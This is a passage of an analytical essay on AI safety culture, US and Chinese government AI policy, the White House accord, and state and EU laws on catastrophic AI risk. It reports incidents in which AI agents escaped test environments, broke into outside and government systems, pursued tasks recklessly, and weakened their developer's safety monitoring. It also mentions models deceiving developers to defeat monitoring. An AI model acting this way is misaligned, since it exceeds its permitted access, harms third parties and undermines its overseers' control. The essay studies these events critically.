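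The companies' documents support the claim about production pressure better than the general studies of competition that Barkett and colleagues cite. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 gave rivals' behaviour as a reason for weaker commitments. Barkett and colleagues also believe that the burden of proof has shifted to people who urge caution, as it did the night before *Challenger*'s last launch. This is only partly true of Anthropic's stated position. The company still thinks developers should make a strong argument for safety before they go ahead, but it no longer promises to wait until it has one.

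The evidence on false assurance is mixed. In his April principles, Altman called OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a language model from 2019, "a misplaced worry", and credited the episode with teaching the company to release systems step by step. GPT-2's harmlessness is weak evidence about far more capable models, though a company can learn more from gradual release than from a count of successes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in its current ones. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, even 20 earlier models without such a flaw would be consistent with a chance of up to 14 per cent per model, and newer models differ from older ones. But Anthropic offers this as one of several arguments, alongside direct tests, and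 lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations.

In 2026 the companies also lost much of their clean record. Barkett and colleagues cite a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Between July and September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but the tests were set up incorrectly and left connected to the internet.

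These cases fit an argument by Kroll and colleagues that safety depends on the whole system of people, software and incentives, and that a model's test scores cannot establish it. They also reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself, because they think it draws attention away from how the parts of that system interact. In their view, a leader could sincerely acknowledge the risk of extinction and still overlook a badly configured test.

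Structural secrecy is the least well supported of the four claims. Barkett and colleagues cite the public departures of safety researchers, but Leike was an executive who complained about priorities, which suggests his superiors heard him and disagreed. Arnold Aldrich at NASA never learned of the engineers' objections, whereas AI company leaders can read their critics in the press. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent. The evidence of deliberate secrecy is stronger. Until May 2024, when journalists exposed the practice and OpenAI abandoned it, the company asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.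 Anthropic's policy now bars agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns, and gives most staff the unredacted risk reports.

The claim about weak oversight is the strongest. Each company writes its own safety policy, tests its own models and decides whether they pass. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that could greatly speed up AI research and the public version omits important information. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but its members are directors of the non-profit that controls the company. Both companies have started to become slightly more open. Anthropic, for instance, has let outside evaluators work inside the company since autumn 2026, though it did so voluntarily.

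Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof" and that resignations and revised policies could also come from organisations learning under difficult conditions. They add that AI developers are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

### Who takes the job

An AI company could behave recklessly even if everyone in it were conscientious. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* begins by observing that, for a company's finances, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy. A company that cared only about money would therefore accept a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world to avoid a certain loss of market share. Its employees would not accept that risk, but the company may end up hiring people who sincerely think the chance is much lower.

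Suppose the true risk is 10 per cent and qualified engineers' estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 20 per cent. On average they are right. If only those who put the risk below 5 per cent take the job, the average inside the company is 2.5 per cent. The employees are all honest, and most of them agree with each other. Training or frank discussion inside the company would do little to correct the error, because the people who disagree work elsewhere.

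An OpenAI employee who commented on the post called selective hiring "very real", but attributed it mainly to people's own choices. Many who fear extinction refuse to join, and others leave because they are stressed or feel sidelined. The employee guessed that the vast majority of staff did not take extinction risk seriously, and knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably dismissed for acting on a fear of extinction, in complicated circumstances. Safety work also found support more easily if it improved the product or prevented an embarrassing failure.

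If this one person's impression is right, most of OpenAI's staff thought extinction far-fetched even though its leaders had signed a warning about it. The reverse was true at NASA in 1986, where engineers feared an accident and managers did not. Leaders in OpenAI's position cannot count on staff to warn them, because few people are looking for the danger.

Anthropic probably selects for different staff than OpenAI does. Amodei says that many people joined because of its responsible practices, so its employees may worry more about the risk. But anyone who thought that building advanced AI was always wrong would be unlikely to apply. The staff may therefore report hazards quickly but be slow to conclude that the company should stop.

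### Whether disclosure shows a safety culture

The companies' willingness to publish bad news is the best argument that they are not repeating the older failures. TEPCO kept its 15.7-metre tsunami estimate from the regulator for nearly three years. In October 2024, by contrast, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy, which outsiders would probably never have discovered otherwise. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that none of the four had made its models much less safe.

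The companies' reports on the 2026 incidents were more serious. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. It then described two more in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI at least did not pretend to understand, which Feynman had accused NASA's officials of doing. But NASA kept flying the shuttle even though its engineers had also carefully recorded the O-ring damage, flight after flight.

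Disclosure is weaker evidence when a company has little choice but to disclose. Several of the incidents involved break-ins at other organisations, and those organisations might have discovered and reported them anyway. Openness can also be good for business, as Barkett and colleagues note that talking about safety is part of some laboratories' commercial identity. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". Anthropic wrote the report's assessment itself and left the closing commentary to the trust.

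The US Navy's submarine programme showed a working safety culture in the 1980s when it found its own complacency and changed how it audited. To judge the AI companies the same way, an outsider would need to know how many incidents they discovered before anyone else did, what they changed afterwards, and how quickly they told the people affected. In at least one case, the delay was too long. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government did not find out until September.

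## What government AI programmes and AI laws say about catastrophic risk

The US government leaves the development of the most advanced AI models to private companies. Since 2024, however, its advisers and the president have described AI as a national race and compared it to the Manhattan Project, the government programme that built the first atomic bombs. Their plans contain little about loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. California and the European Union require developers to address this risk, and a growing number of national leaders have warned about it. Of the American and European laws on advanced AI, only the EU's gives a public authority clear power to take a dangerous model off the market.

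### The 2024 commission and the Genesis Mission

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every area of thought and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Congress would offer AI and data-centre companies multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority.

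The recommendation does not mention that people might lose control of such systems, name anyone to assess the danger, or set a condition for stopping. The commission defined them as systems that would outperform people at everything, and people would find such systems hard to supervise. That was a reason to address control, even though the recommendation was only a few lines long and Congress could have filled in the details. Three years before they tested their bomb, the physicists of the original Manhattan Project had asked whether it could end life on Earth.

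President Trump made the same comparison a year later, in the order of 24 November 2025 that launched the Genesis Mission. He called the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but its purpose is to speed up science rather than to build AGI. Trump told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, data and laboratories, and to use them to train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 270 days to demonstrate the system on at least one scientific problem.

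The order's rules on classified data, suppliers and the vetting of users protect the system from outsiders, but it does not mention loss of control. This omission matters less here than in the commission's plan, because a model that predicts how materials behave is unlikely to escape control. However, biotechnology is one of the mission's fields, and an agent directing an automated laboratory could do serious harm there. The energy secretary must report every year on the system's capabilities, users and scientific results, but the order does not require a record of accidents or near misses. The secretary can halt the work but is also responsible for its success. The department had the same conflict when it approved experimental reactors to meet Trump's deadline of 4 July 2026.

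### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The companies agreed to four steps, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor will check them again. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

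The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. This commitment covers an early form of loss of control, and three of the signatories had recently disclosed such incidents. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also just confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

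The accord creates no legal duties, though the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn its steps into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to "self-police", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). On the same day, Vice President Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

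Görgen objects that no public authority will receive the companies' reports or be able to punish them. The companies therefore still decide whether to stop. They sometimes do, as when OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. But five of the six had promised more at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below limits they had set. None of the four steps that Mascellino lists includes a condition for stopping.

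The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on several at a meeting with the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the directors' committees "will aim" to meet by then to review compliance.

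In that order, the auditors will start work before there are standards to audit against, and the directors may review compliance with standards that have only just taken effect. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The Nimrod's safety case also had an outside adviser, who signed it off without reading the reports. An AI company will choose and pay its own auditor. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to published standards and investors can sue them for negligence.

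### What official warnings have led to

Governments acknowledged the danger well before the accord. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models, and the companies made their Seoul promises six months after the summit. But in June 2025 the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the American institute's name and told it to focus on standards and innovation.

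In September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an international appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. The signatories warned of "serious risks to safety and security" and noted that AI systems had recently got round safeguards during tests (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They wanted binding safety measures (AFP, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026), including compulsory testing and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

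The office of Finland's President Stubb counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the European Commission.

Støre had explained the reasoning a few days earlier, after a researcher at Anthropic warned publicly about the speed of development. He argued in NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. The comparison is good because AI executives have signed warnings about extinction and kept developing the technology. But Norway regulates its own arms makers, while the leading AI companies are based abroad, so Støre could only try to persuade the governments that have authority over them.

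Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, welcomed such calls but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Seven weeks after the appeal, governments, researchers and large AI companies issued a declaration in Paris, pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). The pledge was more specific than the appeal but weaker than the binding rules the appeal's signatories had asked for.

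China's ruling party published a stronger warning that month in its theory journal, Qiushi. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, said that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI systems could threaten human survival if they began to improve themselves very rapidly. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

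An essay in Qiushi indicates what officials may safely say, but it doesn't require developers to do anything. It may also be partly tactical, because a country that is behind gains by persuading the one ahead to slow down. A better test of the party's belief would be whether China accepted limits on its own companies that put them at a disadvantage.

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Days later, according to Rugaber and colleagues, Trump asked, "Why would I want to do anything?" and said he had not wanted to cooperate much because the United States was ahead.

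### The argument over racing

The best-known case for a national AI project is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects that AI far more capable than people will give its owner a decisive military advantage, and he thinks private companies cannot protect it from Chinese spies. He also argues that a lead makes AI safer, because a country one or two years ahead of its rivals could pause to solve a safety problem. A lead of only a month or two would be too short for that.

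Katzke and Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that such a race defeats its own purpose. If the winner will dominate everyone else, its rivals have a strong reason to attack or sabotage its project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, similarly argues that a large AI project needs data centres too big to hide, which a rival could disable. A race also gives each side less time to make sure it can control what it builds.

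The disagreement depends partly on what each government expects the other to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 95 | 50 |
| Government races | 85 | 70 |

If the government is certain what its rival will do, it should do the same. When the rival holds back, winning is not worth the added danger of an accident. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 50 + 45*p* on average and racing is worth 70 + 15*p*, so the government should hold back if *p* is above two-thirds. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which two governments that would both prefer restraint may race anyway because neither trusts the other.

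Announcing a national project would lower the rival's estimate of *p* and make the rival more likely to race. But someone who thinks winning is worth more than 95, even after allowing for accidents, would race whatever the rival did, and more trust would not change that. Trump seems to hold this view, since he said there would be no "second place".

It therefore matters whether the rival is racing. The journalist Garrison Lovely complained that the 2024 commission offered little evidence that China had a state programme to reach AGI first. A programme can also continue after the evidence changes, as the Manhattan Project did after the fear of a German bomb had gone.

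Aschenbrenner's argument about safety also works only if the leader is willing to slow down and let its lead shrink. On the day of the accord, Trump said the United States was "leading by a lot" and promised never to stifle AI's growth. He gave the lead as a reason for continuing at full speed, whereas on Aschenbrenner's reasoning it allowed the leader to pause without being overtaken.

Racing can also make officials less likely to heed warnings. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), an opinion article, argues that once AI leadership counts as a matter of national security, the administration can treat any slowdown as dangerous. A researcher who asks for a delay must then show that an accident is a greater threat than China, much as the engineers had to prove that *Challenger* was not ready to launch. If the government classified the work, as it did at Los Alamos,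 outsiders could not check whether a warning was justified.

People in the American industry have so far continued to speak about the risks of AI despite talk of a race. Amodei said at the White House that AI had "very real risks", and he and other executives have called publicly for slower development. But they own or run their companies, and a government employee on a classified project would have much less freedom to speak.

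### What the law requires

Four sets of rules oblige developers to disclose something about catastrophic risk.

| Rules | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | Can an authority stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Mainly developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and with annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same companies | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | No |
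| EU AI Act, enforceable against these developers since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable general models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| US securities law | Any company selling shares to the public | Investors' losses, up to the price of the offering | No, only the sale of shares |

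For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine for one violation would be $1 million in California and $1.5 billion in the EU. Only the EU fine could influence when the company releases a profitable model.

### California and New York

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. California law therefore covers loss of control, which the commission's recommendation and the Genesis order omit.

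Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks, and must then follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, where an accident could happen before the public knows the model exists. Employees who report a catastrophic danger have legal protection from retaliation.

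The big developers have published such frameworks. Anthropic's, for example, covers sabotage by AI systems and loss of control as well as weapons. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows how the law can turn a company's promise into a legal duty. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because each company decides how strict its own framework is.

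SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A rule like this might have made NASA's managers hesitate before claiming a risk of 1 in 100,000. But SB 53 exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it would apply more easily to lies than to honest underestimates. A prosecutor would need to see the developer's internal estimates to tell them apart.

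Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so many of the 2026 break-ins would probably not qualify. A model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state is not due to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. For now, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported or whether the number is rising.

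The New York law is similar but requires reports within 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Legislators in both states first tried to restrict what developers could do, but the laws they ended up with mainly require disclosure.

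Supporters of the weaker laws can reply that nobody yet knows how to write a sound technical standard for these models, and that disclosure will give regulators the information they need to write one. This argument is reasonable if legislators later use the information. They may not get the chance, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

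### The EU code and risk culture

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. A developer can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, but the Act still applies to both.

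The code lists four risks that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signatories must set their own limit on acceptable risk beforehand and justify it to the EU's AI Office. They may go ahead with a model only if its risks are within that limit. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Signatories need to publish summaries of their reports only where this would help to assess or reduce the risks, so the public sees less than the regulator.

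One measure in the code requires signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture". The phrase is as broad as the "safety culture" of the Chernobyl reports, but the code lists signs of it that someone could check before an accident. Leaders should communicate the company's risk framework clearly, and staff should be able to challenge decisions about risk. Incentives should discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risk should have enough independence. In anonymous surveys, staff should say that they feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. The company should also act on reports and not punish those who make them.

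NASA in 1986 would probably have done badly on several of these points. But a survey would miss the effect of selective hiring, because staff who see little danger may feel free to speak and have nothing to report. An inspector could look for this effect by comparing the staff's risk estimates with those of equally qualified people elsewhere, though the code does not require this comparison.

### What a prospectus must admit

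A company selling shares to the public in the United States must describe the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company is liable for investors' losses if the prospectus contains a material falsehood or leaves out something needed to make it accurate, even if the mistake was honest. The usual legal protection for forecasts does not apply to an initial public offering.

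Anthropic came under these rules when it went public in November 2026. The rules reverse the incentive that TEPCO faced. A company going public may be sued for omitting a risk, while an extra warning does it little harm, so lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of.

For the same reason, a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe. The law does not require a probability, and a company can list a remote danger next to a likely one without saying which is more likely. Amodei's public estimate of 25 per cent was more informative to investors than a warning without a number.

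The rules also protect only investors, who cannot lose more than they invested, however many other people a disaster kills. A prospectus can therefore be legally complete and still give the public little idea of the danger.

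## Proposals to require leaders to acknowledge risk and state their goals

Existing disclosure laws make AI companies describe catastrophic risks, but they don't make the companies' leaders say how likely they think a catastrophe is or what would make them stop. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list about 400 research questions on how governments might respond to advanced AI. In a chapter on a possible US national AI project, they ask how to get "explicit acknowledgement of risk from leadership" and how to ensure that the project has "explicitly benign goals".

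Barnett and Scher oppose such a project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, and think that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. They want governments to build the means to halt AI development worldwide, and eventually to use them. They see a high risk that a national project would lead to loss of control, war or lasting authoritarian rule. They still discuss how to run one because a government might start one anyway, and better rules could make it less dangerous or help its leaders see that they should stop.

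They leave both questions open and point to earlier writing on what a trustworthy AI project would look like.

### What a trustworthy project would need

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes what an AI project would need before a researcher who cared about the common good should join it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote it in 2017, and colleagues published it five years later. He thought a project needed trustworthy leaders, secrecy about discoveries, strong security and enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less careful rivals. It also needed a commitment to the common good and an "alignment mindset", a shared expectation that making AI pursue the intended aims will be very hard and dangerous.

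He graded each quality. The grades for commitment and mindset show how little a public statement may amount to.

| Grade | Commitment to the common good | Alignment mindset |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Leaders don't openly praise dictatorship, and speak vaguely about democracy and sharing the benefits | Some leaders vaguely understand that AI won't automatically do what they want |
| Improving | Leaders openly favour treating people well, and would release a cancer cure if they had one | Leaders expect alignment to take some extra effort, and know that some uses are less safe than others |
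| Adequate | Leaders aim for something like what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly, and put not destroying humanity ahead of their other good ideas | Everyone expects alignment to be extremely hard; the project writes down its safety assumptions and monitors whether they are true |

Signing a statement that AI could be dangerous is only a token acknowledgement of risk. Yudkowsky warned that leaders do not fully commit a project to the common good by "vaguely nodding along or publishing a mission statement".

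Yudkowsky also thought that leaders who don't already understand the danger can't tell useful paranoia from empty talk about safety, so they can't pick good advisers. He concluded that, in practice, a project would have to trust either him or his colleague Nate Soares. A government can't write a law around a standard that only its author can apply, but an inspector could check one part of it: whether a project has written down its safety assumptions and what it did when one proved false. According to a colleague's comment under Yudkowsky's text, MIRI said in 2017 that it did not believe any existing project met all the conditions.

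In *Honest organizations*, a short essay from 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that an AI project could win its competitors' trust by employing people with a strong reputation for honesty. Outsiders could ask these employees whether the project was keeping its promises. This works only if the employees know what the project is doing, and a classified project would tell most of them little.

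Honesty also doesn't guarantee caution. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Christiano said he was very uncertain how far any developer would go to avoid catastrophe "when push came to shove". He thought people's behaviour would affect the outcome more than technical research done in advance, but would be harder to influence. He guessed that without competition the problem might be a third as large. A leader could therefore sincerely acknowledge the risk and still be unable to slow down alone.

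Holden Karnofsky, in *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, considered who should hold power in an organisation whose work might change the world. An ordinary company is controlled by shareholders, who invested to make money. A non-profit's board can do almost anything by simple majority, and often answers to nobody. Founders who keep most of the voting shares are close to dictators. Giving everyone in the world a vote would work badly for a small, little-known company. Karnofsky had spoken to the heads of several organisations who were struggling with this choice, and he worried that their structure would become harder to change as more people acquired a stake in it.

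He accepted that much depends on an organisation's people and habits, but thought written principles could still greatly affect informal power. This is a good reason to write an acknowledgement down even if no court will enforce it. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but the staff forced them to reverse the decision. If the company had already agreed in writing on when the board should step in, the directors could at least have cited that agreement.

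### A design for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse turns concerns like these into detailed rules for a government project to build AGI. She takes no position on whether the government should start one.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AGI project to have a team that only estimates risk. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, distinguished assessing a risk from managing it. Assessment should only describe the danger, whereas management involves judging what it is worth paying to reduce it. If people mix the two, their view of what they can afford can distort their estimate of the risk. The council did not recommend separate staff for each task, because it feared that the two groups would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that rivalry with other countries would put so much pressure on the estimates that an AGI project should separate the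 staff anyway, and hold weekly joint meetings.

The team would report before training a model, after the main phase of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more data or systems. In each report, it would estimate the probability of every kind of disaster that could result from moving to the next stage. It would also estimate the total risk of a catastrophe and of human extinction, and forecast the risk several stages ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that there is no well-established way to calculate these figures, but expects estimates for the next stage to be better than long-range ones.

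A separate risk team would have exposed the thousandfold gap between the estimates of NASA's engineers and managers. But separate analysts can still give their sponsor the answer it wants, as happened in NASA's plutonium studies. An AGI project would have to stop its managers from cutting the risk team's budget or replacing its head.

At each checkpoint the technical staff would also present a safety case to a civilian board of experts, and the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Congress would give the board this power by law. Requiring a supermajority makes the board more likely to stop a project whose safety case has a serious flaw. Suppose each of five members independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the flaw and voting no. The board would stop the project 16 per cent of the time if three yes votes were enough to proceed, and 47 per cent of the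 time if four were needed. The benefit is smaller when members defer to each other, and the requirement will also block some safe models.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing the board roughly as presidents appoint members of the NRC. This may not protect the board, because President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025, and members of an AGI board could expect the same if they voted against a president who wanted to win a race.

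Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a "resolution mechanism" for staff who disagree with their managers. Many government dissent channels only ensure that leaders hear an objection. The NRC has a stronger process, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews the case. She wants the AGI project to copy this process and let a representative argue for the objector, who could then stay anonymous. An objector who lost could appeal.

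A panel takes time, and the engineers who opposed *Challenger*'s launch had only one evening to make their case. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants any member of the technical staff to be able to stop a training run at once, as workers at Toyota can stop a production line. Keeping it stopped would need approval from increasingly senior people. She recognises that someone might abuse this power to sabotage the project, and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause.

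Finally, the leaders would plan from the start how the project should end. They would have to decide how to use a decisive lead in AI without violence, without taking away other countries' sovereignty and without provoking an attack. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this may be impossible, in which case the leaders should turn to diplomacy. A separate office would track rivals' progress, because the people building AGI would have a motive to exaggerate that progress.

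Hastings-Woodhouse expects that it will be possible to build very advanced AI before anyone can write a convincing safety case for it. If she is right, following her rules would mean stopping development, perhaps for years. A safety system should do this if the danger is real, but it also gives a government in a hurry a strong reason to adopt the reporting rules without the board's veto.

### The case for making leaders sign

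The argument for requiring leaders to acknowledge risk depends on three claims: that leaders who deny a risk will not pay to reduce it, that signing a statement either changes a leader's mind or shows that the leader doesn't believe it, and that leaders can't satisfy the requirement with stock phrases.

Past programmes mostly support the claim that people won't pay to reduce a risk they deny. Soviet designers left the RBMK's control rods alone while people assumed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. General Groves was an exception. He suspected that the doctors worried about the Trinity test were spreading alarm, but he still let them have monitors and an evacuation force, which cost little compared with the bomb. Acknowledging a risk removes denial as an obstacle to spending on safety, but it doesn't guarantee the spending. NASA formally recorded in 1982 that the shuttle's booster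 joint had no reliable backup, and kept flying the shuttle. The heads of three AI companies signed a warning about extinction in 2023 and went on building more powerful models.

The effect of signing is easier to study in company accounts. After frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must now sign every quarterly and annual report. They certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls on its reporting. Anyone who wilfully signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to 20 years.

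Companies became more careful with their accounts after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) found that they reported losses sooner and did less to flatter their earnings. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that manipulation of the accounts increased until 2002 and then declined, but that companies began to change their operations to reach earnings targets, for example by cutting spending. These studies can't show how much of the change came from requiring executives to sign the accounts, because the Act also tightened the rules for auditors and the accounting scandals had frightened executives.

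In the summer of 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to certify their recent accounts. Investors seem to have learned little from seeing who signed. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no clear reaction in share prices. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) did find a small rise for banks, whose accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to judge. If that result is right, a signature is most informative when people can't check the facts themselves, and almost nobody outside a secret AI project could check them.

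The requirement did sometimes expose people who didn't believe what they were signing. Weston Smith, the finance chief of the hospital company HealthSouth, testified that he at first refused to certify its false accounts in August 2002. He then signed, but went to the authorities the following March. Smith had to choose between lying and losing his job, as an acknowledgement is meant to make leaders do. The company's chief executive, Richard Scrushy, also signed, but said he had known nothing of the fraud. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. His acquittal shows how hard it is to prove what a leader believed, even when investigators can prove that the numbers were false.

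There is little evidence that signing a document in itself makes people more honest. A well-known 2012 psychology paper reported that people cheated less if they signed a form at the top instead of the bottom. A larger study in 2020 failed to reproduce the effect, and the journal retracted the original paper in 2021 because the data in one of its experiments appeared to be fabricated. These studies compared two places to sign, so they don't show whether signing itself has an effect.

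A more plausible effect is that leaders ask more questions before they sign. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, many executives have made subordinates certify their own parts of the accounts, which gives them a reason to report problems to their superiors. Having to sign doesn't automatically make people ask questions, as the case of the Nimrod's signatories shows, and Britain's duty-holder system is an attempt to encourage them to do so.

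The claim about stock phrases has the weakest support. Regulators fixed the wording of the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, so every executive signs nearly the same text. More specific disclosures have also failed. The Act requires companies to report material weaknesses in their financial controls. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, found that only a minority of the companies that later had to correct their accounts because of such weaknesses had reported them at the time.

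Their next study, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015), suggests a reason. It found that among companies that corrected their accounts, those that had already admitted a weakness were more likely to be sued and to lose their managers than those that had not. Investors and directors may have concluded that managers who knew of a problem and didn't fix it were more to blame than those who claimed not to know. The effect is to punish candour, and TEPCO's staff feared much the same when they kept quiet about tsunamis.

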